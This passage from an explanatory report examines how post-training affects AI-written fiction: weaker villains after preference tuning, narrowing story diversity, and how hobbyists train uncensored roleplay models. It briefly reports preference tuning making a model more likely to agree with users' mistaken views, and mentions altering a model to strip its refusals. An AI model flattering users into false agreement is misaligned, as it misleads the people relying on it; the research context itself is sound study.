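| Immoral characters, storyline quality | 26.66 | 39.95 |

Jun and colleagues report that the overall gap between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.53 to 7.63 after preference tuning. (The averages in their table put the first gap at 4.33, which makes the growth slightly larger.) The immoral characters' overall score still rose because the judge rated the stories much higher, but their fidelity score fell by almost half. The difference in fidelity between moral and immoral characters was small enough to be chance before tuning, but grew to 9.66 points afterwards.

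The stories were told better but the villains were less convincing, which is what we would expect from softening. Judged on storytelling alone, the tuning would seem to have helped. A later round of training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, improved the overall scores again and narrowed the gap to 6.53, but the immoral characters' fidelity recovered only to 7.58.

### Is safety tuning the cause?

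Yi and colleagues argue that safety tuning makes models worse at playing villains, and point to the Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training. Claude Opus 4.1 was near the top of Arena, a public ranking of general chatbots, but came 16th of 18 in their villain ranking. However, the study doesn't measure how much safety tuning each model received, and the other results don't match the models' reputations. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max came last. Its score fell by 0.65 points between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, and that of xAI's Grok-4 fell by 0.56, compared with 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grok is one of the programs that the romance writer Coral Hart found willing to write graphic sex, so a model that seldom refuses can apparently still play egoists badly.

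The scores for individual traits also fit the theory only in part. Negative traits drew an average penalty of 3.41, against 3.16 for positive ones, as one would expect if safety tuning were at work. But loyal paragons drew a penalty of 3.43, about the same as manipulative egoists at 3.42, and loyal villains drew 3.74, even though no developer trains a model to avoid loyalty.

Both studies rely mainly on language models to judge villains, and those models have also been through post-training. Deceit is especially hard for them to judge. A skilled manipulator sounds kind, so a model checking each speech against the word "cruel" could mark down a performance that a human reader would admire.

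Jun and colleagues offer two arguments that GPT-4o wasn't simply favoring nice characters. First, three people rated a sample of the output from two models and, like GPT-4o, scored immoral characters lower, by 0.50 and 0.24 points on a five-point scale in the longer scenes. Second, the team devised a remedy that strengthens the immoral parts of a profile while the model writes, and GPT-4o gave the resulting villains higher marks for fidelity, which a judge that simply preferred nice characters would not have done. Both arguments are reasonable, but only one person rated each character, and the human check didn't cover the versions of OLMo before and after preference tuning, so that comparison rests on GPT-4o alone.

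Villains may also be harder to write regardless of how a model is trained. To play a liar, a model has to keep track of what is true, what the character says and what the other characters believe, which is seldom necessary for a paragon. OLMo already had a gap of more than four points before its preference tuning, and Jun and colleagues accept that aversive content such as conflict and manipulation may be inherently harder to model. Rarity is a weaker explanation. Villains make up only 2.6% of the portrayals that Yi and colleagues collected, but this cannot explain their main result, a drop in scores at the egoists, because egoists are more common than paragons.

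The researchers rewrote character profiles to try to separate the effect of a character's morality from that of the character's other traits. When they made moral characters immoral but kept the basic biographical details, one large Qwen model's score fell from 38.06 to 15.89. Changing only the characters' goals lowered it to 25.95. This is good evidence that immoral content itself lowers the score. It probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because characters who were immoral from the start scored 29.66 with the same model, nearly twice as much as the converted ones. Turning a hero into a villain field by field may produce an inconsistent character.

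The before-and-after comparison avoids most of these problems because the characters and the judge stay the same and only the model changes. However, the change, preference tuning, was not purely about safety. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developer's report on the model family, preference tuning also used 24,096 prompts about Python programming, 26,134 about science and more than 35,000 about following instructions precisely. The "before" version had also already had some safety tuning. One safety dataset, which teaches models when not to comply, supplied 10,957 prompts to the earlier stage and 2,203 to preference tuning.

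*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that about half of Olmo 3's 260,000 preference pairs match an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a very small Qwen model, and treat the large model's answer as better. A GPT model judged nearly all the other pairs, so people did not choose most of the preferred answers. If OLMo-3.1 followed the same recipe, much of its preference tuning trained it to write like a larger assistant model, and it may have picked up that model's mannerisms along with its competence.

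One of those manners, agreeableness, could matter for villains. The same study found that preference tuning made a smaller Olmo 3 model more than twice as likely to agree with a user's mistaken or doubtful views, and that the pairs of large and small Qwen answers contributed more to this than the GPT-judged pairs. An agreeable model might well write a manipulator who gives in too soon. One of the raters' complaints about Claude's version of the Maeve scene was that she gives up a valuable secret for too little in return. Nobody has shown that agreeableness weakened OLMo's villains, but it would produce the same pattern even without any training against dark content.

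Evidence from ordinary literary fiction also suggests a cause broader than safety tuning. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue the openings of 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*. An emotion classifier then labelled every sentence. About 20% of sentences in the human originals expressed conflict, compared with about 47% in the base model's continuations. After all the post-training, the model's figure was about 7.5%, while its share of neutral sentences had risen from 13% to 45%, compared with 29% in the originals. The combined share of conflict and surprise also fell in models from Alibaba, Meta and Google.

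Conflict fell, but so did the share of sentences expressing surprise or curiosity, from about 33% to 13%. Curiosity is not unsafe, so training against harmful content does not fully explain the change. Sadness stayed comparatively stable once the model had learned to follow instructions, which suggests that the training made the stories calmer rather than simply more cheerful. The study also found that the stories became more alike, and it does not attribute the change to any particular training data.

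Jun and colleagues found, using GPT-4o as the judge, that a round of general preference tuning made one model's immoral characters much less faithful to their profiles. None of these studies directly tested the effect of safety examples, which would require training two copies of one model on the same data, leaving the safety examples out of one, and having human readers compare the villains without knowing which copy wrote them. Whether the softening comes from safety examples or general preference tuning matters to people who alter open-weight models, because removing refusals may not undo softening that came from training the model to sound like a good assistant.

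## Does tuning make stories more alike, and is safety the cause?

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another. A novelist who asks a model for ten openings to a story about a lighthouse murder wants ten different ones. Diversity can't be judged from a single story, so someone who reads only the first opening can't tell whether the other nine are nearly the same.

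The loss of variety can be large. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers to each of a set of open-ended prompts from the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B. On average, 8.13 of the base model's ten answers were distinct, compared with 2.58 for the post-trained version. But the post-trained answers were also far better, scoring 7.62 against the base model's 1.28 when a separate model graded their quality, so developers have a good reason to accept the loss of variety.

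### How raters' taste narrows the choice

One explanation, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue for in *Verbalized Sampling*, is that the people who rate answers favor familiar text even when it is no better, much as people in psychology experiments like things they have encountered before. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The researchers measured familiarity with a base model's probabilities, because a base model gives high probability to the sort of thing people usually write. Raters tended to find the more familiar answer more helpful. But the pairs were matched only on correctness, so some familiar answers may have been rated higher because they were clearer.

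Many developers now use models as raters, as the Allen Institute did for much of Olmo 3, but this may not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which model judges favored text that was easy for them to predict, regardless of its source.

Zhang and colleagues write a rater's score as

score = quality + α × log(base probability)

where α is the pull of familiarity. It would be zero for a rater who was indifferent to familiarity, and the researchers estimated it at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. Preference tuning pushes the model towards high scores, with a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the base model. The best compromise gives each answer a new probability proportional to

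(base probability)^γ × exp(quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Whenever raters favor the familiar, γ is greater than 1, and likely answers gain at the expense of unlikely ones.

Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, so γ is 3. The base model opens the lighthouse story in one of four ways, all equally good. Tuning cubes the probability of each opening and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Opening | Before tuning | Cubed | After tuning |
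|---|---|---|---|
| A storm gathers over the lighthouse | 40% | 0.064 | 64% |
| The keeper polishes the lamp at dawn | 30% | 0.027 | 27% |
| The brothers argue about a debt | 20% | 0.008 | 8% |
| The keeper describes the corpse | 10% | 0.001 | 1% |

The model can still write all four openings, but one story in a hundred now opens with the corpse, down from one in ten. The chance that two requests produce the same opening rises from 30% to 49%.

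Raters will seldom like four openings equally, which narrows the choice further. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that small differences in score become exponential differences in probability. With β at 0.3, scoring 0.3 higher than another opening multiplies an opening's relative probability by 2.7. With β at 0.1, the same difference multiplies it by 20. If raters find the storm slightly more pleasant than the corpse, tuning can all but eliminate the corpse. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore blame the training objective itself, because its optimal solution is a narrow range of answers.

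### Numbers, games and poems

If this account is right, tuning should exaggerate whatever the base model already leans towards. In a simple example from *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked each model 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with Meta's own post-trained version and three versions from a public recipe called Tulu, one of them tuned only on example answers. The base model's numbers were fairly even, with 7 slightly ahead. All the post-trained versions favored 7 more heavily, and Meta's gave it most of the time.

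The models also played rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that had access to the probability of each move and countered the most likely one, so only an unpredictable player could do well. In hide-and-seek, the larger base model won 75.5% of rounds and Meta's post-trained version won 31%. The Tulu version trained only on example answers won 53.1%, while the two versions that had also gone through preference tuning won about a third.

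In their test closest to fiction, West and Potts asked the larger models for four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People compared pairs of poems from the base model and two post-trained models, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. They found the base model's poem the most original on all four topics but never the most pleasant. Its coffee poem describes adenosine and caffeine dancing through the speaker's receptors until "neurotransmitters go insane", while a Tulu poem calls coffee "a soothing friend".

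Overall preference correlated with pleasantness (an average rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If raters elsewhere have similar taste, preference tuning would reward pleasant, soothing writing. The test was small, with five poems per model on each topic, and originality is not the same as merit. The base model's poems typically ranked in the bottom half for preference, although one won its contest.

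### Stories from the same prompt

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories of a few hundred words written from 44 prompts on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post ideas and others write the stories. They paired human stories only if both had appeared within 15 minutes, to make it unlikely that one author had borrowed from the other. Ten models each wrote two stories for every prompt.

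Readers often disagree about how creative a story is, so the researchers used an easier task. A judge reads a reference story and two candidates written to the same prompt, then picks the candidate whose narrative is closer to the reference. Annotators in India and Nigeria judged 100 of these sets, with two judgements per set, and agreed on 86%.

| Reference story by | Candidates by | Usual choice | Sets |
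|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Another person, or a model | The model (72.7%) | 11 |
| A model | The same model, or a person | The same model (100%) | 7 |
| A model | A different model, or a person | The different model (91.1%) | 28 |
| A model | The same model, or a different one | The same model (88.9%) | 18 |

These numbers are small, so the researchers also automated the task. GPT-5 broke each story down into themes, actions and outcomes, and a program measured how close the breakdowns were. This method agreed with the annotators 82% of the time. For most of the larger models, a second story by the same model was closer to the reference story than the other candidate was in 80 to 90% of comparisons. When a person wrote the reference, another person's story was closer in only 30.8%.

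That comparison is a little unfair to the models because it sets two stories by one model against stories by two different people, and one person writing twice to the same prompt might also repeat herself. But stories by different models also resembled one another. When the reference story came from a model and a person wrote one of the candidates, the human story was the closer match at most 16.8% of the time.

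A person's story is usually closer to a model's than to another person's. This can happen when the model's story lies in the middle of the human stories, just as a point on the rim of a wheel is closer to the hub than to most other points on the rim. Thennal D K and Hatzel call this central story a "mean" narrative.

The effect was strongest in the most capable models. In a second test, GPT-5 judged whether another person's story or a model's was closer to a given person's story. The other person's story won 6.8% of comparisons against leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, 21.6% against mid-sized open models and 50% against small OLMo models. The small models' stories were closer less often because they were so unlike human ones, not because they were more varied. The researchers attribute the trend to both scale and post-training, but leading commercial models differ from small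 open ones in much more than size.

The OLMo versions give cleaner evidence about post-training because they share a base model. Of all the models tested, the version trained only on example answers repeated itself least, and stories became more alike after preference tuning. Thennal D K and Hatzel left out the base model, which couldn't write a coherent story of the right length.

Two common remedies did little. In one, the researchers showed each model all the stories that it and the other models had already written for a prompt, and asked for one as different as possible. The models repeated themselves somewhat less, but their stories were still much closer to each other than to human ones. The researchers also raised the temperature, which flattens the probabilities the model uses to pick each token. This cut self-similarity from 99.2% to 76.9% in the OLMo version fine-tuned only on example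 answers, but hardly affected the preference-tuned versions.

In the four-opening example, a temperature of 3 would exactly undo the cubing. But a real model applies temperature to every token, so raising it makes both unusual plots and wrong words more likely.

### Methods that work better

Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model for several answers at once, each with its probability. They reason that a request for one coffee joke produces the most typical joke, while a request for five with probabilities produces something like the range the base model learned. In their tests on poems, stories and jokes, this method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from a direct request and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

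The probabilities may not be the part that helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or worse. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage, compared with 77.6% for the original wording of Zhang and colleagues' prompt. The answers were short and were not stories, but a novelist could reasonably start by just asking for ten openings in one message.

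In another approach, by Wang and colleagues, a base model and its post-trained version write one text together, switching between words. In the best version of the system, the post-trained model writes the next token if its most likely choice is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model writes the token if its predictions include many plausible continuations, and the post-trained model writes it if one continuation is obvious. In the lighthouse story, the base model might make the corpse the subject of the first sentence, and the post-trained model might finish the sentence properly. The base model contributed most near the start of a text.

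Across several measures, the system improved diversity and quality jointly by 21.3% over the best earlier methods that need no retraining. Four expert annotators compared its output with the post-trained model's on two sets of open-ended prompts. They judged the system's output more varied in 79% of comparisons on one set and 63.9% on the other, and rated its quality higher. Its longer stories also varied more in their turning points and emotional intensity. Pairing two post-trained models instead brought almost no benefit.

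In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler mixture that blends the two models' probabilities for every token. Diversity rose modestly for most of the models they tested, but Llama 3.1 8B did not improve on their main measures.

Both methods suit open-weight models whose developers have also published the base version, because the user has to run the two versions together. This means that the base version, which never learned to refuse, also influences the text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that more diversity could mean more harmful output and recommend ordinary content filters.

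### Which stage of training is responsible?

Peeperkorn and colleagues followed two generations of OLMo models through post-training, generating 50 stories for each of 53 prompts. Training on example answers reduced diversity, preference tuning reduced it much more, and the final stage, which rewards checkable answers, had little effect. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study of why the same names keep appearing in generated stories, cites a similar result by Liu, in which training on example answers preserved diversity and preference tuning reduced it.

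Results from the newer Olmo 3 complicate this. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks from story writing to mathematics. It compared the model's Think version, which reasons before answering, with its Instruct version, which answers directly.

| Change in diversity, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
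|---|---|---|
| Training on example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Preference tuning | −4% | −23% |
| Final training on rewards | +4% | −5% |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% |

In both versions, training on example answers reduced diversity more than preference tuning did. Think learned from about 2.3 million answers written by two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that it took on their narrow range. Instruct started from that narrowed model and regained some diversity by training on answers from more sources, then lost much of it in preference tuning. Think had little diversity left to lose by the time it reached preference tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that training on examples can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the data.

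Preference tuning is therefore an important cause of similar stories, but not always the largest. How much variety it removes depends on how much earlier training has left, and a model can become repetitive from imitating a few other models before preference tuning begins.

Karouzos and colleagues estimate that the base model's 16 attempts at a story amounted to 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for either finished version. The finished versions' vocabulary became more varied while their meanings converged, so a reader might not notice that three differently worded storms begin the same story. But a model used as a judge rated the finished versions' stories above the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Versions trained without example answers or preference tuning kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but their stories were no better than the base model's.

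### Is safety tuning to blame?

Much of the narrowing happens where safety is irrelevant, such as in choosing the number 7 over 4. On a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct's final stage of training removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's, because it rewarded correct answers and one method came to dominate. The mechanism that GX-Chen and colleagues describe would work the same way whether the scores were for safety, charm or arithmetic.

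These results don't rule out safety tuning as a partial cause of the loss of variety. Stock refusals are very repetitive, and a model that avoids cruelty produces a narrower range of plots. The story experiments also used fairly tame prompts. Peeperkorn and colleagues removed inappropriate and offensive ones, and r/WritingPrompts bans harmful content. Safety tuning could therefore make murder stories much more alike without affecting these results.

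Like the question about villains, this one needs a test that varies only the safety data. No published experiment seems to have done this and then counted distinct stories, though two come close. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, compares two models that differ only in their safety training, one taught to refuse and the other to give the most helpful safe answer. But both received the same amount of safety training, so even counting their stories wouldn't show what a model without safety training would write. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) adds safety data step by step, but it measures how often attacks on the model succeed.

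On present evidence, most of the lost variety probably comes from post-training in general, so removing refusals may not restore it. If safety tuning had blocked the fourth lighthouse opening, with the corpse, removing the block would let the model write it again, but only about once in a hundred stories, because preference tuning had already made it rare. Training data can also make an uncensored model's stories more alike. Hartford's WizardLM learned mostly from ChatGPT's answers, which is close to the single-teacher training that Karouzos and colleagues advise against when variety matters.

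## How are fiction and roleplay models made, and do they write better?

People can remove a model's refusals without new writing data, but its prose will stay much the same. To change the prose, they train the model on fiction. Most who do this are hobbyists or small companies, and they describe their methods in model cards, the notes that accompany a model on sites such as Hugging Face.

The recipes differ a lot, even between two releases that both started from 24-billion-parameter models by the French company Mistral. The developer dphn made *Venice Role Play Uncensored*, a roleplay and adventure model, with the chatbot service Venice.ai, which then adopted it as its default. An individual who goes by zerofata made PaintedFantasy v4.1 for creative, character-led roleplay, including erotic roleplay. Featherless' *MS3.2 PaintedFantasy v4.1 24B* (2026) dates that model to 16 February 2026.

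### Choosing the stories

Makers can train these models on text that people or other models wrote. FriendliAI's *Ministral 3 14B writer sft rp v3* describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose maker chose 42,366 roleplay sessions between people, nearly all with two writers, and a median of 14 turns. The maker also set a limit of 50 for each character name, presumably so that the model wouldn't give new characters the same few names.

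AI Dungeon's developer used language models to write its training examples. Players kept complaining that modern models wouldn't let them fail or die, according to AI Dungeon's *Wayfarer-12B*. To make a harsher model, the company had one language model narrate adventure scenarios from the game while another played. Neither could see the other's reasoning, so the player could surprise the narrator. Each adventure ran for 8,000 tokens or until the main character died. The resulting examples include many stories in which the hero loses, which would be rare in a polite assistant's answers.

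zerofata, in *Painted Fantasy v4.1*, lists a mixture of tame and sexual roleplay, stories, Reddit writing prompts, creative instructions and ordinary chat. It comes to about 25 million tokens, or roughly the length of 180 novels. The model learned to produce 17.5 million of these tokens. The rest were probably context, such as the user's side of each conversation.

More training text does not necessarily help. The first version of PaintedFantasy used about 3.6 million tokens of examples, according to zerofata's *MS3.2 PaintedFantasy 24B*. The third version used 31 million, according to Featherless' *MS3.2 PaintedFantasy v3 24B*, but zerofata then cut the figure to 26 million, and finally to 25 million by removing repetitive conversations.

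### Removing stock phrases

Hobbyists use "slop" to mean the phrases, images and names that models overuse. *Antislop* (2025) describes a way of finding them. The researchers have a model answer many creative writing prompts, count its words and short phrases, and compare the counts with human writing. Without the comparison, they would mostly find words and phrases that are common in all writing. The list depends on the genre, since a phrase that is overused in fiction may be fine in a business report. The researchers then train the model to avoid the phrases on the list.

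Telling a model to avoid clichés works badly. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also looked at stock opening lines, and in one case an instruction to avoid slop raised their concentration from 32.5% to 53.8%. Antislop training worked better, halving the concentration of English openings in a version of Google's Gemma. But the model's most common Spanish opening didn't change, which suggests that this kind of training removes particular phrases without making the model less repetitive in general.

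To clean the PaintedFantasy data, zerofata had the open-weight model GLM-4.7 rewrite the roleplay and the model-written stories, using hand-edited examples as a guide, and discarded any rewritten reply that didn't lower the slop score. This cut slop by about 25% in each set, and zerofata thought some of the model's descriptions became noticeably more creative. But GLM-4.7 has its own writing habits, and a score based on known phrases won't detect new ones.

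Repetition within one conversation is a separate problem. Once a model has written that a character clenched his jaw, the phrase stays in its context, and the model may well use it again. zerofata noticed this soon after releasing version 4 and made version 4.1 to reduce it. To do this, zerofata compared the messages in each training conversation by meaning and word frequency, rewrote the repetitive ones, and dropped any conversation that was still too repetitive. "Repetition isn't fixed, but it's improved," zerofata writes.

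### From text to model

**Continued pretraining** trains the model further on its original task, predicting the next token in ordinary text, but the text is now mostly fiction. This should change the model's vocabulary, its rhythm and its predictions of what happens next in a story. Venice Role Play Uncensored went through two stages of this training. dphn doesn't list the texts, but Felladrin describes using roleplay transcripts and fiction for the same step in *Minueza-3-95M-RP*, a model about 250 times smaller. For the first PaintedFantasy, zerofata tried a small amount of text from Japanese light novels and a fan wiki for the fantasy series *Frieren*. The model's knowledge of the lore of those series improved slightly, more than its style did.

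**Supervised examples** show the model a character description, a conversation and a good reply. From them the model learns how long a reply should be, whose point of view to take, and that the user decides what the user's own character does. Long training on plain text can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, so makers often finish with these examples. dphn used only a light round of them and describes the resulting model as good at following instructions.

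Training examples can also limit the styles a model writes well. AI Dungeon trained Wayfarer first on 180,000 general instruction examples and then on an equal mix of text adventures and roleplay. All of it was in the second person and present tense ("You peer into the darkness"), and the company warns that other styles may come out worse. A novelist who wants a first-person, past-tense narrator would probably do better with another model.

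**Preference pairs** work here as they do at the large companies, except that they reflect the maker's taste instead of that of company raters. In the lighthouse story, the keeper might lie calmly to the constable in the chosen reply and break down and confess in the rejected one. zerofata removed pairs in which the chosen reply resembled the earlier conversation more than the rejected one did, because training on them would have rewarded repetition.

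zerofata also added pairs about cybersecurity and general chat to steady the model. Creativity took "a small hit", in zerofata's opinion, but better logic made up for it. That fits the evidence that preference tuning reduces variety, and it suggests that hobbyists face much the same trade-off as the companies whose prose they dislike.

**Merging** combines the weights of several related models, for instance by averaging them, with no further training. People hope to combine one model's dialogue with another's grasp of plot. FriendliAI's *Magistry-Painted-Cydonia-24B* merges PaintedFantasy v4.1 with two other community models, and Hugging Face lists 57 merges that include Wayfarer. Merging takes little compute, but it is hard to tell which of the original models improved or worsened the prose.

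### The numbers on model cards

dphn's card reports no test of the model's writing, and zerofata's gives only impressions. When a card for an uncensored model does include figures, they are often a count of refusals and a measure of how far the model has moved from the original.

Featherless lists a version of PaintedFantasy v4.1 that another person altered to remove more refusals. The original refused 80 of 100 test prompts, and the altered version refused 4. The original's high count is surprising because zerofata calls it uncensored. It probably refused so often because such tests mostly use requests for harmful instructions, whereas PaintedFantasy was trained to write adult fiction. A refusal count like this measures only whether a model will answer, so it can't show how well the model writes fiction.

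The other figure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the next token:

D = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the original model's probability for token x, Q(x) is the altered model's, and the sum runs over every possible token. Two identical models have a divergence of zero.

Suppose the text so far is "When he saw the body, the keeper felt", and the original model continues with "remorse" 60% of the time and "nothing" 40% of the time. If the altered model's probabilities are 55% and 45%, the divergence is D = 0.6 × log(0.6/0.55) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.45), or about 0.005. The altered PaintedFantasy has a divergence of 0.0056.

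Featherless reasonably takes the low figure as a sign that the alteration preserved the original's abilities. But the alteration would also preserve the original's faults, and in this example the keeper still feels remorse more often than not. The figure is also an average, so particular scenes can change more than it indicates. And since training on fiction is meant to make a model write differently, a successful fiction model should show a fairly high divergence from the model it started as.

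### Blind tests with readers

The best evidence that training on fiction can improve prose comes from a closed model. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author.

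The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained each copy to write the excerpts from their descriptions. So these models learned their style from published prose, whereas much of the PaintedFantasy data had passed through another language model.

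The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

| Chance that the reader chose the AI passage | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, on closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, on quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, on closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
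| General readers, on quality | 57% | 70% |

(The figures for the fine-tuned models are the researchers' estimates, and those for the prompted models follow from the odds ratios they published.)

The trained writers preferred the AI's writing only after fine-tuning, while general readers already slightly preferred it before. Similarly, in a blind New York Times quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. A model meant only to please general readers may therefore need little special training.

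Part of the improvement came from using fewer clichés. Before fine-tuning, trained writers tended to reject passages that detection software recognized as AI, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, the software flagged only 3% of the passages, down from 97%, and clichés no longer had a measurable effect. The amount of text by each author made almost no difference. The typical cost was $81 per author.

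This is good news for hobbyists who spend time cleaning data, but the test was very different from typical roleplay. Nobody had to keep a character consistent for 50 turns, and the human writers were imitating other people instead of writing in their own voices. The study also didn't examine whether the models softened dark scenes.

Smaller academic tests also favor models trained for roleplay. In *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), five doctoral students judged which conversations best captured a character, using 20 scenes with each of three small models. The versions trained for roleplay won 70% of comparisons with their original models. None of this training was meant to make a model uncensored, so the results support teaching roleplay but don't show whether removing refusals helps.

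### Comparisons with frontier models

A fine-tuned model can be much better than the model it started from and still be worse than the best closed models. For *MemRole* (2026), Li, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on scenes from 64 novels and tested them on 11 other novels. Before replying, the model reasons about which of the character's past experiences bear on the present choice. The researchers also removed hints about the character's decision from the prompt, so the model had to infer it. GPT-5.5 scored the conversations out of 100.

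| Model | Overall | Character fidelity | Storyline quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.49 | 69.84 | 73.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.45 | 57.95 | 70.78 |
| MemRole-32B | 64.25 | 56.73 | 70.82 |
| CoSER-70B, an earlier roleplay model | 51.54 | 47.67 | 60.93 |
| Qwen3-32B, MemRole's starting model | 49.05 | 43.62 | 53.11 |

The training closed about two-thirds of the gap between Qwen3-32B and Claude. Claude's largest remaining leads were about 14 points in consistency with the storyline and about 13 in character fidelity, but it led by only 3 points in storyline quality. On a separate multiple-choice test of characters' motives, MemRole scored 69.83%, higher than every other model, including Claude at 65.18%.

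Twenty people familiar with roleplay also preferred MemRole to its starting model and to older roleplay models, but Li and colleagues didn't show them any frontier models. The comparison with Claude therefore relies on GPT-5.5's judgement, in a test that MemRole's makers designed.

Language models' judgements are a weak basis for ranking roleplay. In *RP-Bench*, lazyweasel collected more than 2,000 votes from 338 people and compared them with AI judges' scores. The ranking from people's votes on single replies had no positive correlation with any AI judge's ranking. lazyweasel also had a model compare 168 pairs of replies twice, with the order swapped, and it changed its answer on 64% of them.

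Rankings also depend on the length of the sample. On single replies, voters favored fairly small models such as Gemma 4 26B, but when they read whole conversations of 12 turns, Claude Opus 4.7 came first and Opus 4.6 second. Readers may like an opening reply, but it doesn't show whether the model will keep track of plot details, such as a character's death, ten turns later.

Even that ranking is imprecise. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1,626 and Mistral Small Creative, a much smaller model, scored 1,536, which would mean that Claude wins about 63% of the time. But the plausible range for Claude's score is 1,416 to 1,847, so the data can't reliably rank one above the other. lazyweasel also lists purple prose and recycled description among the main flaws of Opus 4.6, and hobbyists try to train away much the same faults.

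None of the 20 models in *RP-Bench* is a community fine-tune, and public leaderboards offer little help in judging them. LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* lists only 13 models for a popular test in which a language model judges answers to 32 prompts. Two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 are at the top, but voters in *RP-Bench* ranked Grok 4.1 13th for whole conversations, so a model that does well on writing exercises isn't necessarily good at long roleplay.

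NC-Bench, one benchmark that does include a community model, measures narrow features of style. The community fine-tune Rocinante 12B scored 82.5% on the *Sentence opener variety* test, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 72.8%. But an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.5%, and few people would consider it the best of the three at writing fiction. Rocinante also beat Claude Opus 4.6, by 48.7% to 34.7%, on *Subordinate conjunction sentence starts*, which rewards opening sentences with words like "although".

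Hobbyists may be starting with models that use more stock AI vocabulary than newer closed models do, so some of their work on slop may only reproduce improvements those closed models already have. Mistral's small models are a common starting point for roleplay, and Mistral Small 3.2 ranked 80th overall, with 12%, on NC-Bench's *AI-ism word frequency*, a test of how well models avoid such vocabulary. GPT-5 came second in one of the test's scenarios with 62.5%, although a score for one scenario isn't directly comparable with an overall score.

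No published study seems to have had readers compare the same dark scenes written by a community fine-tune, the model it was tuned from and a current frontier model, without knowing which model wrote which. The frontier models in these tests are also no longer the newest. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5, which Koenitz and colleagues included in their benchmark. On current evidence, if a frontier model will write a novelist's murder scene, its draft will probably be better than a fine-tune's, particularly if the scene depends on a long plot. If the frontier model refuses an explicit scene, the novelist has to choose among permissive models, and the evidence comparing those is mostly makers' opinions and users' habits.

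### What the training can cost

Some makers openly report their models' weaknesses. The person who trained the 14-billion-parameter model on human roleplay says that it makes things up slightly more often, and that it "often straight up fails" without a good character description. The maker considers an old Mixtral model smarter and sums up the result as "fun model, fun experiment, mission incomplete". On the model card, the maker attributes the poor comprehension to the small size of the starting model, so it isn't clear how much the training contributed. Testing the model on ordinary reasoning before and after training would settle this, but makers seldom publish such results.

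A model can also drift towards whatever its training examples contain. In an early case, KoboldAI warned that its erotic model Shinen was unsuitable for tamer stories. The same can happen with violence. AI Dungeon's guidebook describes a later Wayfarer model as tuned for an "overly pessimistic world", where people are unkind and the environment "loves to inflict pain on you". Players who choose that model know about its pessimism, but in a quiet story about two brothers mending a boat, a model that tends towards disaster is as unhelpful as one that always writes a happy ending. Mixing in tame material, as zerofata did, should reduce the drift, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

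Another common complaint is that characters never say no. If the user tells the constable to stop asking about the missing brother, a well-written constable becomes more suspicious, but an agreeable model has him apologize and go home. Removing refusals doesn't fix this, and could make it worse if the model becomes more obedient in general. Wayfarer's training addresses the problem more directly because it includes opponents who win. Refusal counts don't separate a model declining a request from a character refusing within the story, so a model can score zero refusals and still be worse at fiction because its characters no longer resist the user.

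## Does adult or violent AI fiction help or harm the adults who use it?

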